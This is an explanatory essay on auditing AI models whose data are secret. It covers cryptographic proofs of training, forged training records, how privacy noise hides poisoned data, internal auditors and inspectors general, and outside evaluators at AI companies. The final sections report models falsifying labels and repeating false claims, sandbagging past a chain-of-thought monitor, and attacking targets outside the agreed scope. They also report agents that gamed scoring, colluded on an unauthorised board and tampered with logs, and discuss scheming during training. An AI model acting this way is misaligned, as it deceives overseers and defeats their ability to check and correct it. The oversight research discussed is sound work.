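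The auditor doesn't have to trust the owner, a chip manufacturer or an intermediary to calculate honestly. The guarantee relies on standard cryptographic assumptions. One version also needs shared numbers that more than 75 participants helped to generate, and it is secure if at least one of them was honest. But no proof can establish that the committed records are true. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues say that ZkAudit does not protect against data poisoning. ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture, though not its weights.

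Proofs take much longer to make than to check. Proving a single training step on one photograph took between 48 and 328 seconds, depending on arithmetic precision, while checking the proof took a hundredth of a second. The owner therefore bears nearly all the cost. Proving how highly a small film recommender ranked a particular film, to within one percentage point, cost $10.59. Checking about 1,000 flower photographs for copyrighted material cost $108. Another audit of the film recommender, which examined how it would behave after different training, cost $8,456 because the owner had to prove the training twice.

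Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare the $8,456 cost of their audit with the $13 million that a large American company pays on average for a financial audit. This comparison is not very informative because a financial audit covers a whole business, while their audit covered only one small recommender. Their image classifiers were also small: they were versions of MobileNet v2, which has about 3.5 million weights, compared with billions in language models.

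According to Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, proving the full training of a language model still takes far too much computation. The largest network in their survey of earlier training proofs has 10.1 million weights, and each training step took about 15 minutes to prove. *zkLLMPoT* proposes proving only how the finished model performs. The auditor decides what to measure, the owner commits to the weights, and the auditor reveals the test texts only after that. The owner then proves the model's score on those texts. The computation needed for this proof does not depend on how long the training took.

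Liang and colleagues estimate that a proof for a 13-billion-weight model and a text of 512 tokens would take 131 seconds. They timed the main operations separately on artificial inputs and added up the times. The owner would also need about half an hour, once per model, to commit to the weights. The estimate is promising, but Liang and colleagues have not yet shown a complete proof for a model of that size.

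The order of the steps matters because an owner who knows the test data in advance can prepare training data that produces a model tailored to the test. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026), such an owner could prove that the model was more than 99% accurate on the test, although it was less than 30% accurate on new data of the same kind. The cryptography worked correctly, since the model did get that score. Six of the nine published methods that Luck and colleagues reviewed were at least partly vulnerable.

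Their remedy is fresh test data that are independent of the model and its training data. Liang and colleagues' procedure allows this, but it shows the test texts to the owner, so the auditor would need new ones for the next audit. An enclave can keep the test data secret and therefore reusable. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits where nobody wants to rely on hardware, and enclaves where the parties trust the manufacturer.

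### Proving which data produced a model

Full cryptographic proofs of training require so much computation that researchers have looked for less demanding evidence that a model came from particular data. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia and Yaghini, 2021) describes a method in which the developer keeps a record of the training, including regular checkpoints and the data used between them. A verifier picks some checkpoints, repeats the training from each one to the next, and compares the results with the recorded checkpoints. The method's original purpose was to settle disputes over who had trained a model, but an auditor could use the same record to check a claim about data.

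The repeated training never gives exactly the same weights, because graphics processors introduce small random differences. The verifier therefore accepts the developer's checkpoint $W_{t+k}$ if it is close enough to the recalculated one, $W'_{t+k}$:

$$d(W_{t+k}, W'_{t+k}) < \delta$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between two sets of weights, and $\delta$ is the largest difference the verifier tolerates. Honest developers fail the check if $\delta$ is too small, but a dishonest developer can pass with invented checkpoints if it is too large.

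Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) show in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that dishonest developers can produce false records that pass, using much less computation than earlier attacks. Verifiers cannot set the tolerance well without a better understanding of the random differences. To save time, they also repeat only part of the training, and a developer who knows how they choose that part can influence the choice. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can prove such a check secure without first solving open problems in the theory of machine learning, such as whether knowing the final weights makes it easier to invent a plausible history for them.

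Outright forgery may be harder than these results suggest. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) considers owners who claim to have trained a model on a different dataset, for instance to hide their use of someone's personal data. It cites research finding that the errors in forged training records are typically larger than the ordinary differences between training runs, so a careful verifier could often detect them. This finding covers particular methods of forgery and does not guarantee that new ones could be detected.

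In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud make forgery harder by calculating the random seed from hashes of all the training data. The seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the records, so changing even one record changes the whole order. A developer therefore cannot easily train on one dataset and then find another that fits the same checkpoints. Choi et al. suggest combining the hashes in a hash tree, so that the developer needs to reveal only part of the data.

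They also found that language models briefly remember the text they have just seen. For a piece of training text $d$ and weights $W$, they measure this as the average loss on unseen texts minus the loss on $d$:

$$M(d, W) = \bar{L}_{\text{unseen}}(W) - L(d, W)$$

$M$ is the model's average loss on unseen texts minus its loss on a training text $d$. If those losses are 3.2 and 3.0, $M$ is 0.2. In an honest training record, $M$ usually rises most at the checkpoint just after the model trained on $d$. If the developer invented the checkpoint or skipped much of the data, the rise is missing or too small. The verifier can then repeat the suspicious part of the training.

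Testing 1% of the data in this way adds about 1.3% to the computation needed for training, not counting any training that the verifier repeats. Choi and colleagues tried it on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights and on other language models with up to 1 billion, far more than in the largest full cryptographic proofs of training. The method does not work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own actions, because nobody can know those results in advance.

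The verifier in this scheme sees the data, the weights and the code, so the scheme alone doesn't solve the agency's secrecy problem. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes running the checks on a group of computers that cannot communicate with the outside world or store anything permanently. The verifier would hold only hashes of the data and weights. *ZKPROV* (2025) aims to prove cryptographically that a language model is tied to an authorised dataset, without proving every step of its training.

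None of this would expose the 250 poisoned records in the agency's data. If they belong to the declared dataset, a valid proof only confirms that the agency trained its model on them. If someone added them secretly, they make up only 0.025% of the data. Choi and colleagues could detect a 5% addition from a different source in one part of training, but they acknowledge that their method misses small additions and cannot yet reveal backdoors.

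### How privacy noise hides poisoned records

Even when only results leave a compartment, they can reveal something about a person. If the auditor asks how many people in C the model scored wrongly, then asks again with one person left out, the difference shows whether the model was wrong about that person. The agency could refuse the second question, but an auditor could get the same information with less obvious questions. LinkedIn therefore protected the results of its trial with differential privacy.

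Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect a result. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let $S$ be any set of possible results. A method $M$ has a privacy budget of $\varepsilon$ if

$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} P[M(D') \in S]$$

A smaller privacy budget gives more privacy but requires more random noise in the results. If the total budget is 0.01, changing one record can make any result at most about 1% more likely, even if the auditor combines the answers to all their questions. For a total budget of $\varepsilon$, changing $k$ records can multiply the probability of any result by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$.

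Now suppose the auditor devises a test for poisoned records that raises a false alarm on clean data 5% of the time. If an insider has poisoned 10 records, the probability of an alarm is at most

$$5\% \times e^{0.01 \times 10} \approx 5.5\%$$

The test is almost useless because it raises the alarm hardly more often than it would on clean data. With 250 poisoned records, the limit is $5\% \times e^{2.5}$, or about 61%. These limits apply to every possible test, and most tests would do worse.

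For example, suppose a program counts poisoned records without error. Under a privacy budget of 0.01, the usual method adds noise with an average size of 100 to the count before releasing it. With that much noise, ten poisoned records are too few to detect reliably. If there were 250, an auditor who accepts false alarms 5% of the time would detect the poisoning about 59% of the time, just below the limit.

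Noise added to protect privacy also hides poisoned records, because it is meant to hide any small group of records. It protects ten patients with a rare disease by keeping the result much the same with or without their records, and it hides ten poisoned records in the same way. Nobody can design noise that protects only the legitimate records without first knowing which ones they are.

A budget of 0.01 is very strict. With a budget of 1, the noise would have an average size of 1, and a count of ten would stand out. But an auditor who splits that budget equally among 100 questions has only 0.01 for each. The agency could avoid the problem by showing the exact count to someone who already has access to C and can investigate what it means, because only results that leave the compartment need noise.

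### Faults nobody thought to ask about

All these techniques check things that someone has specified in advance, whereas auditors often find faults by reading the material without knowing what to look for. OpenAI's reviewers read a programming test and discovered that it required a function name the task didn't mention. The caseworkers in C who write "confirmed" on every closed case would be just as hard to catch with a prepared question. Even a flawless proof that every record has a valid label wouldn't expose them, because "confirmed" would count as valid.

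Liang and colleagues caution that a proof of a model's score on chosen texts is not a broader guarantee about the model's safety or origin. Beers and Toner, by contrast, argue that privacy, security and intellectual property are no longer conclusive excuses for keeping outside researchers out. Their argument is fair when the auditor wants an error count or a test score, but less convincing when the auditor doesn't yet know what to look for.

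Remote execution is the most useful of these techniques for exploring, because the auditor can base each question on the last answer. Suppose the auditor asks how often each label occurs in C and learns that every closed case is "confirmed", compared with 60% in A and B. That is suspicious enough to justify asking, for example, whether the label ever changes after an appeal. But the owner has to approve each program, and if there is a privacy budget, every answer uses some of it. The auditor would also have to think to count the labels.

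Letting someone read a few hundred case files in C would be quicker. Once that person had noticed the problem, the techniques would become much more useful. The auditor could write a program to count the affected cases, and the agency could prove it had run the program on all 100,000 records.

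## Independent auditors within the organisation

An auditor employed by the organisation is independent if they do not answer to the people whose work they audit. The agency could add one of its own employees to compartment C's access list and have them report to someone other than C's manager. That employee could then read C's case files without the agency having to admit an outsider.

This independence has limits. C's deputy manager would not be independent, because C's manager decides the deputy's pay and promotion. An auditor from the agency's inspection office would be independent of C's manager, but not of the agency's director if the director appoints the head of that office. A rough way to find the limit is to follow the auditor's and C's chains of command upwards until they meet. The person at that point and anyone above them can put pressure on the auditor. An auditor may therefore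 be free to report that a caseworker mislabelled some records, but not that the director ignored a warning about them.

### The argument for insiders

The main argument for internal auditors is that an organisation can show them material it would never show an outsider. To do a good audit, they must also be able to recognise a fault and report it to someone who will act.

Suppose an internal auditor has a 90% chance of getting access to the faulty records in C, a 30% chance of recognising the fault, and a 50% chance of persuading anyone to fix it. The overall chance of a fix is $0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.5$, or 13.5%. An outside specialist might have only a 30% chance of getting access, but a 60% chance of recognising the fault and a 90% chance of getting it fixed, because they can publish what they find. Their overall chance is about 16%. These numbers are invented, and slightly different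 ones would favour the insider, so whether insiders audit better depends on how they actually do at all three steps.

### How banks check their own models

American banks have long had employees check models that their colleagues built, such as those that estimate credit risk. In 2011 two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on this work. In the letter introducing it, the Federal Reserve called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed, and said this depends on "incentives, competence, and influence".

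According to guidance published by the deposit insurer FDIC (2024), a model's validators should generally be people who neither built it nor use it, and who have no stake in whether it passes. They need explicit authority to challenge developers and take problems to more senior staff, and their own boss needs enough standing to get the problems fixed. Banks can also tie validators' pay to the quality of their reviews.

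Validation under the 2011 guidance has three main parts:

- **Checking the design.** Validators examine the developers' assumptions and whether the data represent the bank's actual customers.
- **Monitoring the model in use.** They check that its inputs are still accurate, that only approved people can change the code, and that the bank logs every change.
- **Comparing predictions with outcomes.** If a model predicts that 200 of 10,000 borrowers will default and 400 do, validators should find out why.

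Validators should also look at cases where staff overruled the model. If the staff usually turn out to be right, the model probably needs rebuilding. If validators find serious faults in a model before a bank first uses it, the bank should either not use it or tightly restrict its use until the faults are fixed.

The regulators also explained why banks can't rely on a model's users to find its faults. Users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them, and they tend to ignore parts of the model that don't affect their performance or pay. In the agency, C's caseworkers would probably complain if the model sent them too many cases, but not if it made their results look better than they were.

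The regulators allowed developers to do some of the validation if someone independent reviewed their work and ran further tests. They also suggested judging validators' influence by whether banks had changed models because of their findings. The agency could apply the same test to its auditors. If they have raised 20 serious objections in five years and nobody has changed a model, a separate reporting line has achieved little.

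In April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the FDIC, replaced SR 11-7. It keeps the idea of effective challenge, but where SR 11-7 called for every model to be reviewed at least once a year, the new guidance lets the timing depend on the model and how the bank uses it. It also gives more weight to the rigour of a review than to the bank's organisational structure. This is reasonable, since a separate department can do poor work, but an outsider can check a reporting line much more easily than the rigour of a review.

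The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, but they can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces material such as text and images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the regulators plan to ask for information about how banks use these systems. For now, the best-established form of internal model checking has no specific federal guidance for the fastest-changing kinds of AI.

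When a bank buys a model, even its own validators may not receive the code, data or methods from the vendor. The regulators advise banks to learn what they can about the model's design and to keep comparing its predictions with actual outcomes. The Michigan researchers who tested Epic's sepsis model were in much the same position as these validators.

At some banks, internal auditors also check whether the validators' work is rigorous, without repeating it. The agency could do this too, with one person testing the records in C and another confirming that the tests took place. But the bank guidance only describes good practice, so it is weak evidence of how often validators stop a bad model.

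### Inspectors general and the right to see secrets

Government departments have a different arrangement. In the United States, an inspector general is an official who works within a department, audits and investigates it, and reports to Congress as well as to the department's head. The DoW Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) cites the law that entitles the office to whatever staff and material it considers necessary. (The Department of Defense has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.)

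Secret work is an important exception. The U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General* gives the defence secretary control over audits that need information about intelligence, sensitive operational plans and certain other national security matters. The secretary can stop such an audit or refuse access, even after the audit has begun, if the secretary decides that national security requires it. The inspector general must then tell several congressional committees within 30 days, and the secretary has another 30 days to give them reasons. The U.S. Code (2021) gives the treasury secretary a similar power.

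A military model trained on intelligence data would probably fall under this exception, so its auditor's right of access is weaker than it first appears. But the secretary can't use this power without Congress finding out. Companies could copy this rule by requiring managers who refuse an internal auditor's request to explain the refusal to the board within a month.

In practice, internal inspectors seem to get access to records even in some very secretive organisations. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) states that the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, did not refuse, delay or restrict access to any records between October 2024 and March 2025. This is good evidence that insiders can get access, although it covers only one agency for six months, and only the records that inspectors asked for.

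Some overseers work outside the agencies they review but can still see those agencies' secret information. Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) has a legal right to all information held by the agencies it reviews, including classified and legally privileged material. The only exception is Cabinet confidences, which protect discussions among ministers.

### The 2020 audit of military AI data

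In the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data and Technology* (2020), internal auditors examined AI across a large, secretive organisation. They asked whether the department had developed rules for AI and whether individual projects protected their data from outside attackers and their own staff.

The auditors first had to find out which projects existed. An office in the department gave them a list of 456, but some were no longer active, so they asked each part of the department to check it and ended up with 446. The original list included nothing classified above Secret, so it probably omitted the most sensitive projects. The auditors visited six projects, four run by the armed services and two by contractors.

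They found weaknesses at all six. Three did not consistently enforce strong passwords or a second login check, and three did not properly monitor what users did on their systems. One contractor's virus scanner skipped subfolders. At a Marine Corps site, the auditors found the master key to the server room unattended on a desk, where anyone could have picked it up and bypassed the electronic lock. The site's chief analyst saw no threat to the network because it wasn't connected to the internet and he trusted the people on the project. The auditors pointed out that authorised staff could easily commit theft or sabotage.

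The lack of monitoring matters most for detecting tampering. If someone at one of these sites had changed 250 labels, an investigator might have had no record of who did it. The auditors examined passwords, locks and networks, but not the training data or the models' answers, so a project could have passed every check and still had thousands of wrong labels.

Six projects were also too few to show how common a problem was. If one in ten of the department's projects had tampered data, a random sample of six would miss all of them about 53% of the time ($0.9^6$), even if the auditors recognised tampering whenever they saw it. The Army said the project the auditors visited might not represent the whole service, because it had fewer than six full-time posts and was not processing classified or sensitive data.

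The auditors also asked the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which coordinated the department's AI work, for some planning information it had been due to submit in 2018. The centre did not provide the information, so the auditors could not tell whether the centre had ever submitted it. They do not say why the centre didn't provide it, so the reason may have been poor record-keeping rather than a refusal.

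Of the 34 recommendations, three were complete when the report came out and 23 had an agreed plan. The other eight were unresolved because department officials had not responded or had not fully addressed them.

### What overseers have examined since

Later reviews have covered more of the department's AI work. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) found that the Pentagon's main AI office was behind schedule. In 2026 the government technology news site MeriTalk reported on an audit of Advana, a Pentagon data platform that draws on 437 other systems. The auditors found that Advana lacked several required controls on its connections to those systems, so a fault in one of them could be hard to catch before it reached the platform's users.

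Inspectors have also evaluated a machine-learning tool, Maven, which picks out and tracks objects or people of interest in images and video from aircraft and satellites. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) summarises a joint evaluation of how well the agency had brought Maven into its work and supplied it to the military. The evaluators found significant progress, but no formal process for deciding which Maven capabilities to develop first.

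The summary mentions no test of how often Maven misidentifies people or objects, or of whether anyone could have tampered with its training data. The full report may contain more, but the DoD Office of Inspector General lists it as classified, with no redacted version. The stated aim was to assess adoption, so the evaluators probably did not investigate the model's errors in depth.

The NSA audit had a similar focus. Congress required the inspector general to examine the agency's efforts to adopt AI, its compliance with a 2022 law and any barriers to faster adoption. The published summary says only that the NSA could strengthen its governance and oversight of AI. An earlier evaluation, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Joint Evaluation of the National Security Agency's Integration of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), is classified. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's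 *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy’s Integration* (2024) also checked compliance with the 2022 law, which made the department mainly responsible for 2 of 13 requirements. These auditors had access, but their instructions led them to examine whether agencies were adopting AI properly rather than whether a particular model works.

Overseers may also choose not to examine a system's use of machine learning. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviewed XKEYSCORE, an NSA tool for searching intercepted internet communications, but one board member, Travis LeBlanc, objected to the result. According to FedScoop, he wanted the board to address the tool's use of machine learning, and complained that it had not followed up on reported rule breaches. The digital rights group EFF reports that he also criticised the board's unwillingness to examine algorithmic decision-making,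 and thought another independent body was unlikely to examine the tool soon. This is one dissenting member's account, but his complaint was about what the board chose to investigate, not about the NSA refusing access.

In the Netherlands, the intelligence oversight committee CTIVD examined the filters that decide which data from bulk interception the services keep. In *Filteren uit een ongerichte stroom gegevens*, it reports that the services used terms inconsistently and lacked some of the checks needed to make the filters work properly. It was also unclear whether the services always followed a rule that sometimes lets them store only metadata (information about a communication, such as who sent it). The filters may not use machine learning, but this examination is closer to what the agency's model needs, because the committee looked at how a system handled its data.

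Canada's review body, NSIRA, may go further. In October 2025 it notified ministers of its *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025), a study of how security agencies define, use and govern AI. NSIRA said it might request access to systems and independently inspect some of them. CJME, a Canadian news outlet, reported that two intelligence agencies had earlier said their security mandates limited what they could tell the public about AI. NSIRA's legal powers should let it see much of what the public can't, but it described this review as a baseline for later ones, so it may not test individual models in much detail.

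### Whether inside auditors have the skill

An auditor needs to understand both machine learning and the work the model is for, and few people do. A machine-learning specialist might test C's data thoroughly without learning what "confirmed" means, while a caseworker would know what it means but might not realise how it affects training. The 2011 bank guidance called for both kinds of knowledge, and having two people work together is probably the simplest way to get them.

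Government bodies may struggle to hire enough specialists. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that an office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. The figure comes from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal departments for Congress. It is only indirect evidence that the inspector general's staff lack skills, because it doesn't cover them. But the two offices are in the same department and probably compete for many of the same people.

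An internal auditor can hire outside experts. The NGA's inspector general, for example, contracted an accounting firm to audit the agency's financial statements. Model audits could work the same way, if the specialists can get clearances. They would see more models than someone who works for a single agency, so they would probably be better at recognising unusual results. The internal auditor would still decide what to examine and make sure the specialists got access.

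### Whether they can report bad news

Internal auditors can publish unwelcome findings. The accountants who examined the NGA's 2025 accounts and the NSA's 2024 accounts could not get enough evidence to say whether the accounts were accurate, and both inspectors general reported this publicly. Similarly, if the agency keeps its AI auditor out of C, the auditor could decline to give an opinion on the whole model and state that C holds 10% of the training records. That would be more honest than approving the model on the basis of A and B, and it would give the director a reason to reconsider access.

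Reporting a problem does not guarantee that anyone will fix it. In June 2026 the defence department's inspector general began checking on recommendations still open from five earlier evaluations. One was a classified 2023 report on military intelligence agencies' use of language technology, and some of its recommendations were still open nearly three years later. Congress can press for action on a classified report, but journalists and outside researchers can do little because they aren't allowed to see the findings.

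Auditors also depend on employees' willingness to talk to them. US law forbids managers to retaliate against staff for complaining to an inspector general. In the six months to March 2025, the NSA's inspector general closed six investigations into alleged retaliation and found no retaliation in any of them. This could mean that retaliation is rare or hard to prove. Staff may be reluctant to speak if colleagues have lost their jobs in a dispute over safety. Three OpenAI researchers did in October 2026, although the company denies that safety concerns were the reason.

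The evidence that internal auditors have good access is stronger than the evidence about their skill and reporting. Inspectors general have stronger access rights than almost any outsider, but their published work contains little about errors or tampering in particular models. An organisation that wants its internal auditors to find those faults has to give them that task and design a team that can do it.

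### An audit team for several compartments

Auditors who can enter only one compartment at a time will miss some faults. Suppose compartment A records that a person committed fraud and compartment C records that they didn't. Each record might look fine to someone who reads only that compartment. Somebody has to compare the compartments to find this contradiction, or an overlap between test and training records.

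The audit team should report to someone senior to everyone who runs the systems it audits. In a company this would usually be the board, and in a government agency the legislature should receive the team's reports as well. Whoever the team reports to should also decide on the chief auditor's pay and dismissal. Otherwise a director who runs one of the systems could punish the chief auditor for a report, even without the power to change it.

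The auditors also need logs that engineers can't alter undetected, such as tamper-evident ones whose latest hash the audit team keeps. The logs should also cover the auditors' own activity, and someone outside the team should keep those records so that auditors, like engineers, don't control the evidence about themselves.

Staff from the different compartments can do much of the reading as a joint review. One reviewer from each compartment would check a random sample of its records and share only the results, so nobody would need to see more than they already can. However, each reviewer answers to their own compartment's manager and may be tempted to overlook mistakes.

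The auditor can test for this by planting errors. Suppose the auditor secretly adds 20 records with known errors to a sample of 500 real ones. C's reviewer reports 18 of the planted errors and 45 errors in the real records. If the reviewer catches real errors at the same 90% rate, the real records contain about 50. If the reviewer had reported only five of the planted errors, the auditor should not trust the count. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so the auditor should treat the 90% as an upper estimate.

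An auditor who needs to read C directly could get access for a limited time. With three auditors and three compartments, permanent access adds up to $3 \times 3 \times 365 = 3{,}285$ days of access a year. If each auditor instead gets 20 days a year in each compartment, the total falls to 180, a reduction of about 95%. The time should start only when the records and the necessary staff are available, so that managers can't use it up with delays. The dates should also vary, or someone in C could wait until the auditors leave before altering the data.

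### The risk of one team seeing everything

An audit team that can read every compartment is an attractive target for spies and a possible source of leaks. FedTech's *Intelligence Community Needs to Improve Cybersecurity, AI Oversight* (2019) reported that US intelligence auditors had warned about "privileged users", staff trusted with broad powers over an agency's computer systems, and wanted the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to manage the risk that one of them would misuse their access. The warning was about people who run computer systems, but the same concern applies to auditors with broad access.

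This risk is easy to underestimate, because adding a few auditors hardly changes the average amount that leaks. Suppose 20 people work in each of the agency's three compartments, and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking its contents in a given year. The chance that all three compartments leak in the same year is less than 0.1%, because that would take at least three separate leaks. If the agency adds three auditors who can read everything and are as trustworthy as the other staff, that chance rises to about 1.6%, because a single auditor can leak all three compartments. The real increase could be larger, since a spy who knew about the auditors would try to recruit them first.

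The agency should let auditors read records but not change them, so that a corrupt auditor can't poison the data directly. A corrupt auditor could still warn an accomplice which records the team will check. To prevent this, the team could commit in advance to a method for choosing records and draw the random numbers only when the check begins. The team should also avoid copying every compartment into one database, because anyone who broke into it would get all the records. For routine counts, it can send a program to each compartment instead.

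The agency could also split access among three auditors, so that one reads A and B, another B and C, and the third A and C. An auditor could then compare any two compartments, but no auditor could read all three. In the same example, the chance that all three leak in one year would fall from about 1.6% to about 0.2%. The auditors could still miss a fault that shows up only when someone compares all three compartments. The arrangement also becomes cumbersome as an organisation grows, because ten compartments make 45 pairs. An agency that size would probably have to cover only the pairs whose records feed the same model, or trust some auditors with more than two compartments.

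## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring in embedded evaluators, who belong to another organisation but work inside the company with some of the access its employees have. This arrangement is a compromise between internal and outside audits. Until then, outsiders had mostly tested nearly finished models for a short time before release.

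### A three-day test of GPT-6 Astra

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Apollo Research tested a near-final version of the model for strategic deception and sabotage in six artificial settings. According to OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo had three days and could read the model's chain of thought on two of those days.

In one setting, Apollo found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%) of a simulated study on the welfare of AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had done so in 36 of 100 runs. When the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. When Apollo asked follow-up questions about the labels it had falsified, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction.

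Despite the apparently large improvement, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence in either direction about its alignment (whether the model pursues the goals its developers intended), because Astra so often showed awareness of being tested and Apollo had so little time. Astra's chain of thought mentioned that it was in a test in 41.1% of samples, rising to 50.6% at the setting that lets the model reason longest. At the lower of these two settings, the figure for GPT-5.5, an older model, was 27.7%. A comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol would have been more useful, but Apollo had no access to that model's chain of thought.

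The 10,000 runs were enough to estimate the 0.17% rate with a margin of error below 0.1 percentage points, but Apollo could not know whether Astra behaves the same way when it thinks nobody is testing it. If Astra never falsifies labels when it recognises a test, and it recognised 41% of these runs as tests, then all 17 cases came from the other 5,900 runs. The rate in those runs would be 0.29%, which is still low. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, as Anthropic found with Mythos Preview. If Astra had silently recognised 99% of the runs, all 17 cases would come from the remaining 100, a rate of 17%. That is an extreme assumption, and Astra may well be as honest as it looks, but three days of testing could not rule it out.

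Awareness of testing also makes bad results harder to interpret. When the UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges, the model attacked targets outside the agreed scope in 60 of 499 runs. An explicit ban on using the internet reduced this to 2 in 500. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, so the institute could not tell whether the model would have attacked real targets. It began further experiments to find out.

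Apollo Research has had similar trouble with other companies' models. Its page *A Science of Scheming*, which lists its tests, includes an October 2026 test of Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon. Argon misbehaved much less than its predecessors, but it also mentioned tests much more often, which made Apollo less confident in the improvement. When Apollo asked Argon whether it was in an evaluation, the model's reasoning included a greeting to the "evaluators reading my chain-of-thought".

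### Six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) records that they worked on OpenAI's premises over a total of six days.

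Greenblatt (2026), summarising the findings, writes that the agents found a way to cheat on every task in the test within four hours. They then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents, which should each have worked in isolation, used an unauthorised message board. METR found that about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

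Questioning a finished model for a few days would probably not have revealed any of this, because it took many agents and several days to develop. The attempt to alter logs is particularly awkward for auditors because tamper-evident logs are usually meant to protect against dishonest employees, and a company whose agents can reach its logs has to protect them from the agents too.

OpenAI kept some control over the investigation. It defined the incident as the events of 7 to 13 July, although the version published by Redwood Research gives the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July. It could also redact the report. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. Readers cannot check this, but the statement makes the report more useful than one with unexplained gaps, because someone who saw the missing material has told them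 how much it matters.

Three people had six days on site, or at most 18 working days between them. As The Decoder reported, METR acknowledges that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. Investigators would have to find out whether agents had deceived people or would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular rounds of training had encouraged the behaviour. They would also judge whether the company's planned fixes dealt with the causes. METR still sees a use for narrower investigations, which can give the public the basic facts sooner.

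### Apollo's argument for examining training

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) argues that outsiders should examine how a model develops, as well as the finished product. It proposes in-depth reviews of post-training, the stage at which developers refine a model that has already learned from a large body of text. Evaluators would look at checkpoints, training data, the signals that reward the model for good answers, and what the developer did when it noticed something wrong.

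The argument is mainly about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Apollo's first premise is that a finished model could scheme without anyone being able to tell. For this to happen, the model would have to be good enough at choosing when to misbehave that nobody caught it, and evaluators would have to be unable to follow its reasoning well enough to predict its behavior in other situations. If either condition fails, a careful test of the finished model should be enough.

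OpenAI's own tests of Astra give this premise some support. When researchers told the model to underperform on questions about dangerous subjects and avoid detection, a monitor that read its chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of its deliberately wrong answers. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra underperforming in secret. However, Astra was following researchers' instructions, so the result doesn't show that it would choose to underperform without them. In a separate test of sabotage, a monitor that could also see the model's actions missed almost nothing.

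The second premise is that scheming is easier to see during training than afterwards. Halfway through training, a model might openly reason about pleasing the graders to protect its own goals. Later, it might keep those goals but stop writing this reasoning down, either on its own or because the developer trained it to stop. An auditor of the agency's risk model could face a simpler version of this problem. If the maintainers saw strange scores in March and retrained the model until the scores looked normal, the March checkpoint would show the problem, but the finished model might not.

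The weakest part of the argument is the premise that scheming would show early signs. Apollo says it is very uncertain about this and acknowledges that scheming could arise without visible signs at any stage. Nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge in ordinary training, so nobody knows what the early signs would look like. Apollo replies that establishing the practice now is worthwhile even if the premise is only plausible. That seems reasonable if the first assessments take few resources, but it isn't a strong reason for a company to hand over its most valuable secrets.

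Developers already investigate their own training runs, and Apollo concedes that they know their systems far better than it ever could. But it argues that outsiders should also examine training, because developers have too little reason to look for scheming. Developers look mostly for faults that make a product worse, and a model that schemes competently may still be an excellent product. Even a developer that searched thoroughly would struggle to convince anyone else, because the evidence is secret. An outsider could read the evidence and publish only the conclusion. Outsiders could also work for several developers and share what they learn about detecting scheming.

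Apollo intends to do these assessments itself, so it benefits if companies accept the argument. But the point about credibility doesn't depend on who makes it. If a company says it examined a secret training run and found nothing, its competitors and the public can't check.

### What evaluators would learn, and what they might leak

One objection to giving outside evaluators records of training is that these records are among an AI company's most valuable secrets. In reply, Apollo Research distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk from secrets that fit into a few sentences. A rival would need many examples of a model's reasoning to train a copy of it, so a company can keep the examples on its own computers and limit how much data leaves. A clever training method is harder to protect because an evaluator who understands it will remember it. The usual safeguard is a nondisclosure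 agreement.

How serious the risk is depends on what the evaluators examine. Apollo describes three kinds of assessment:

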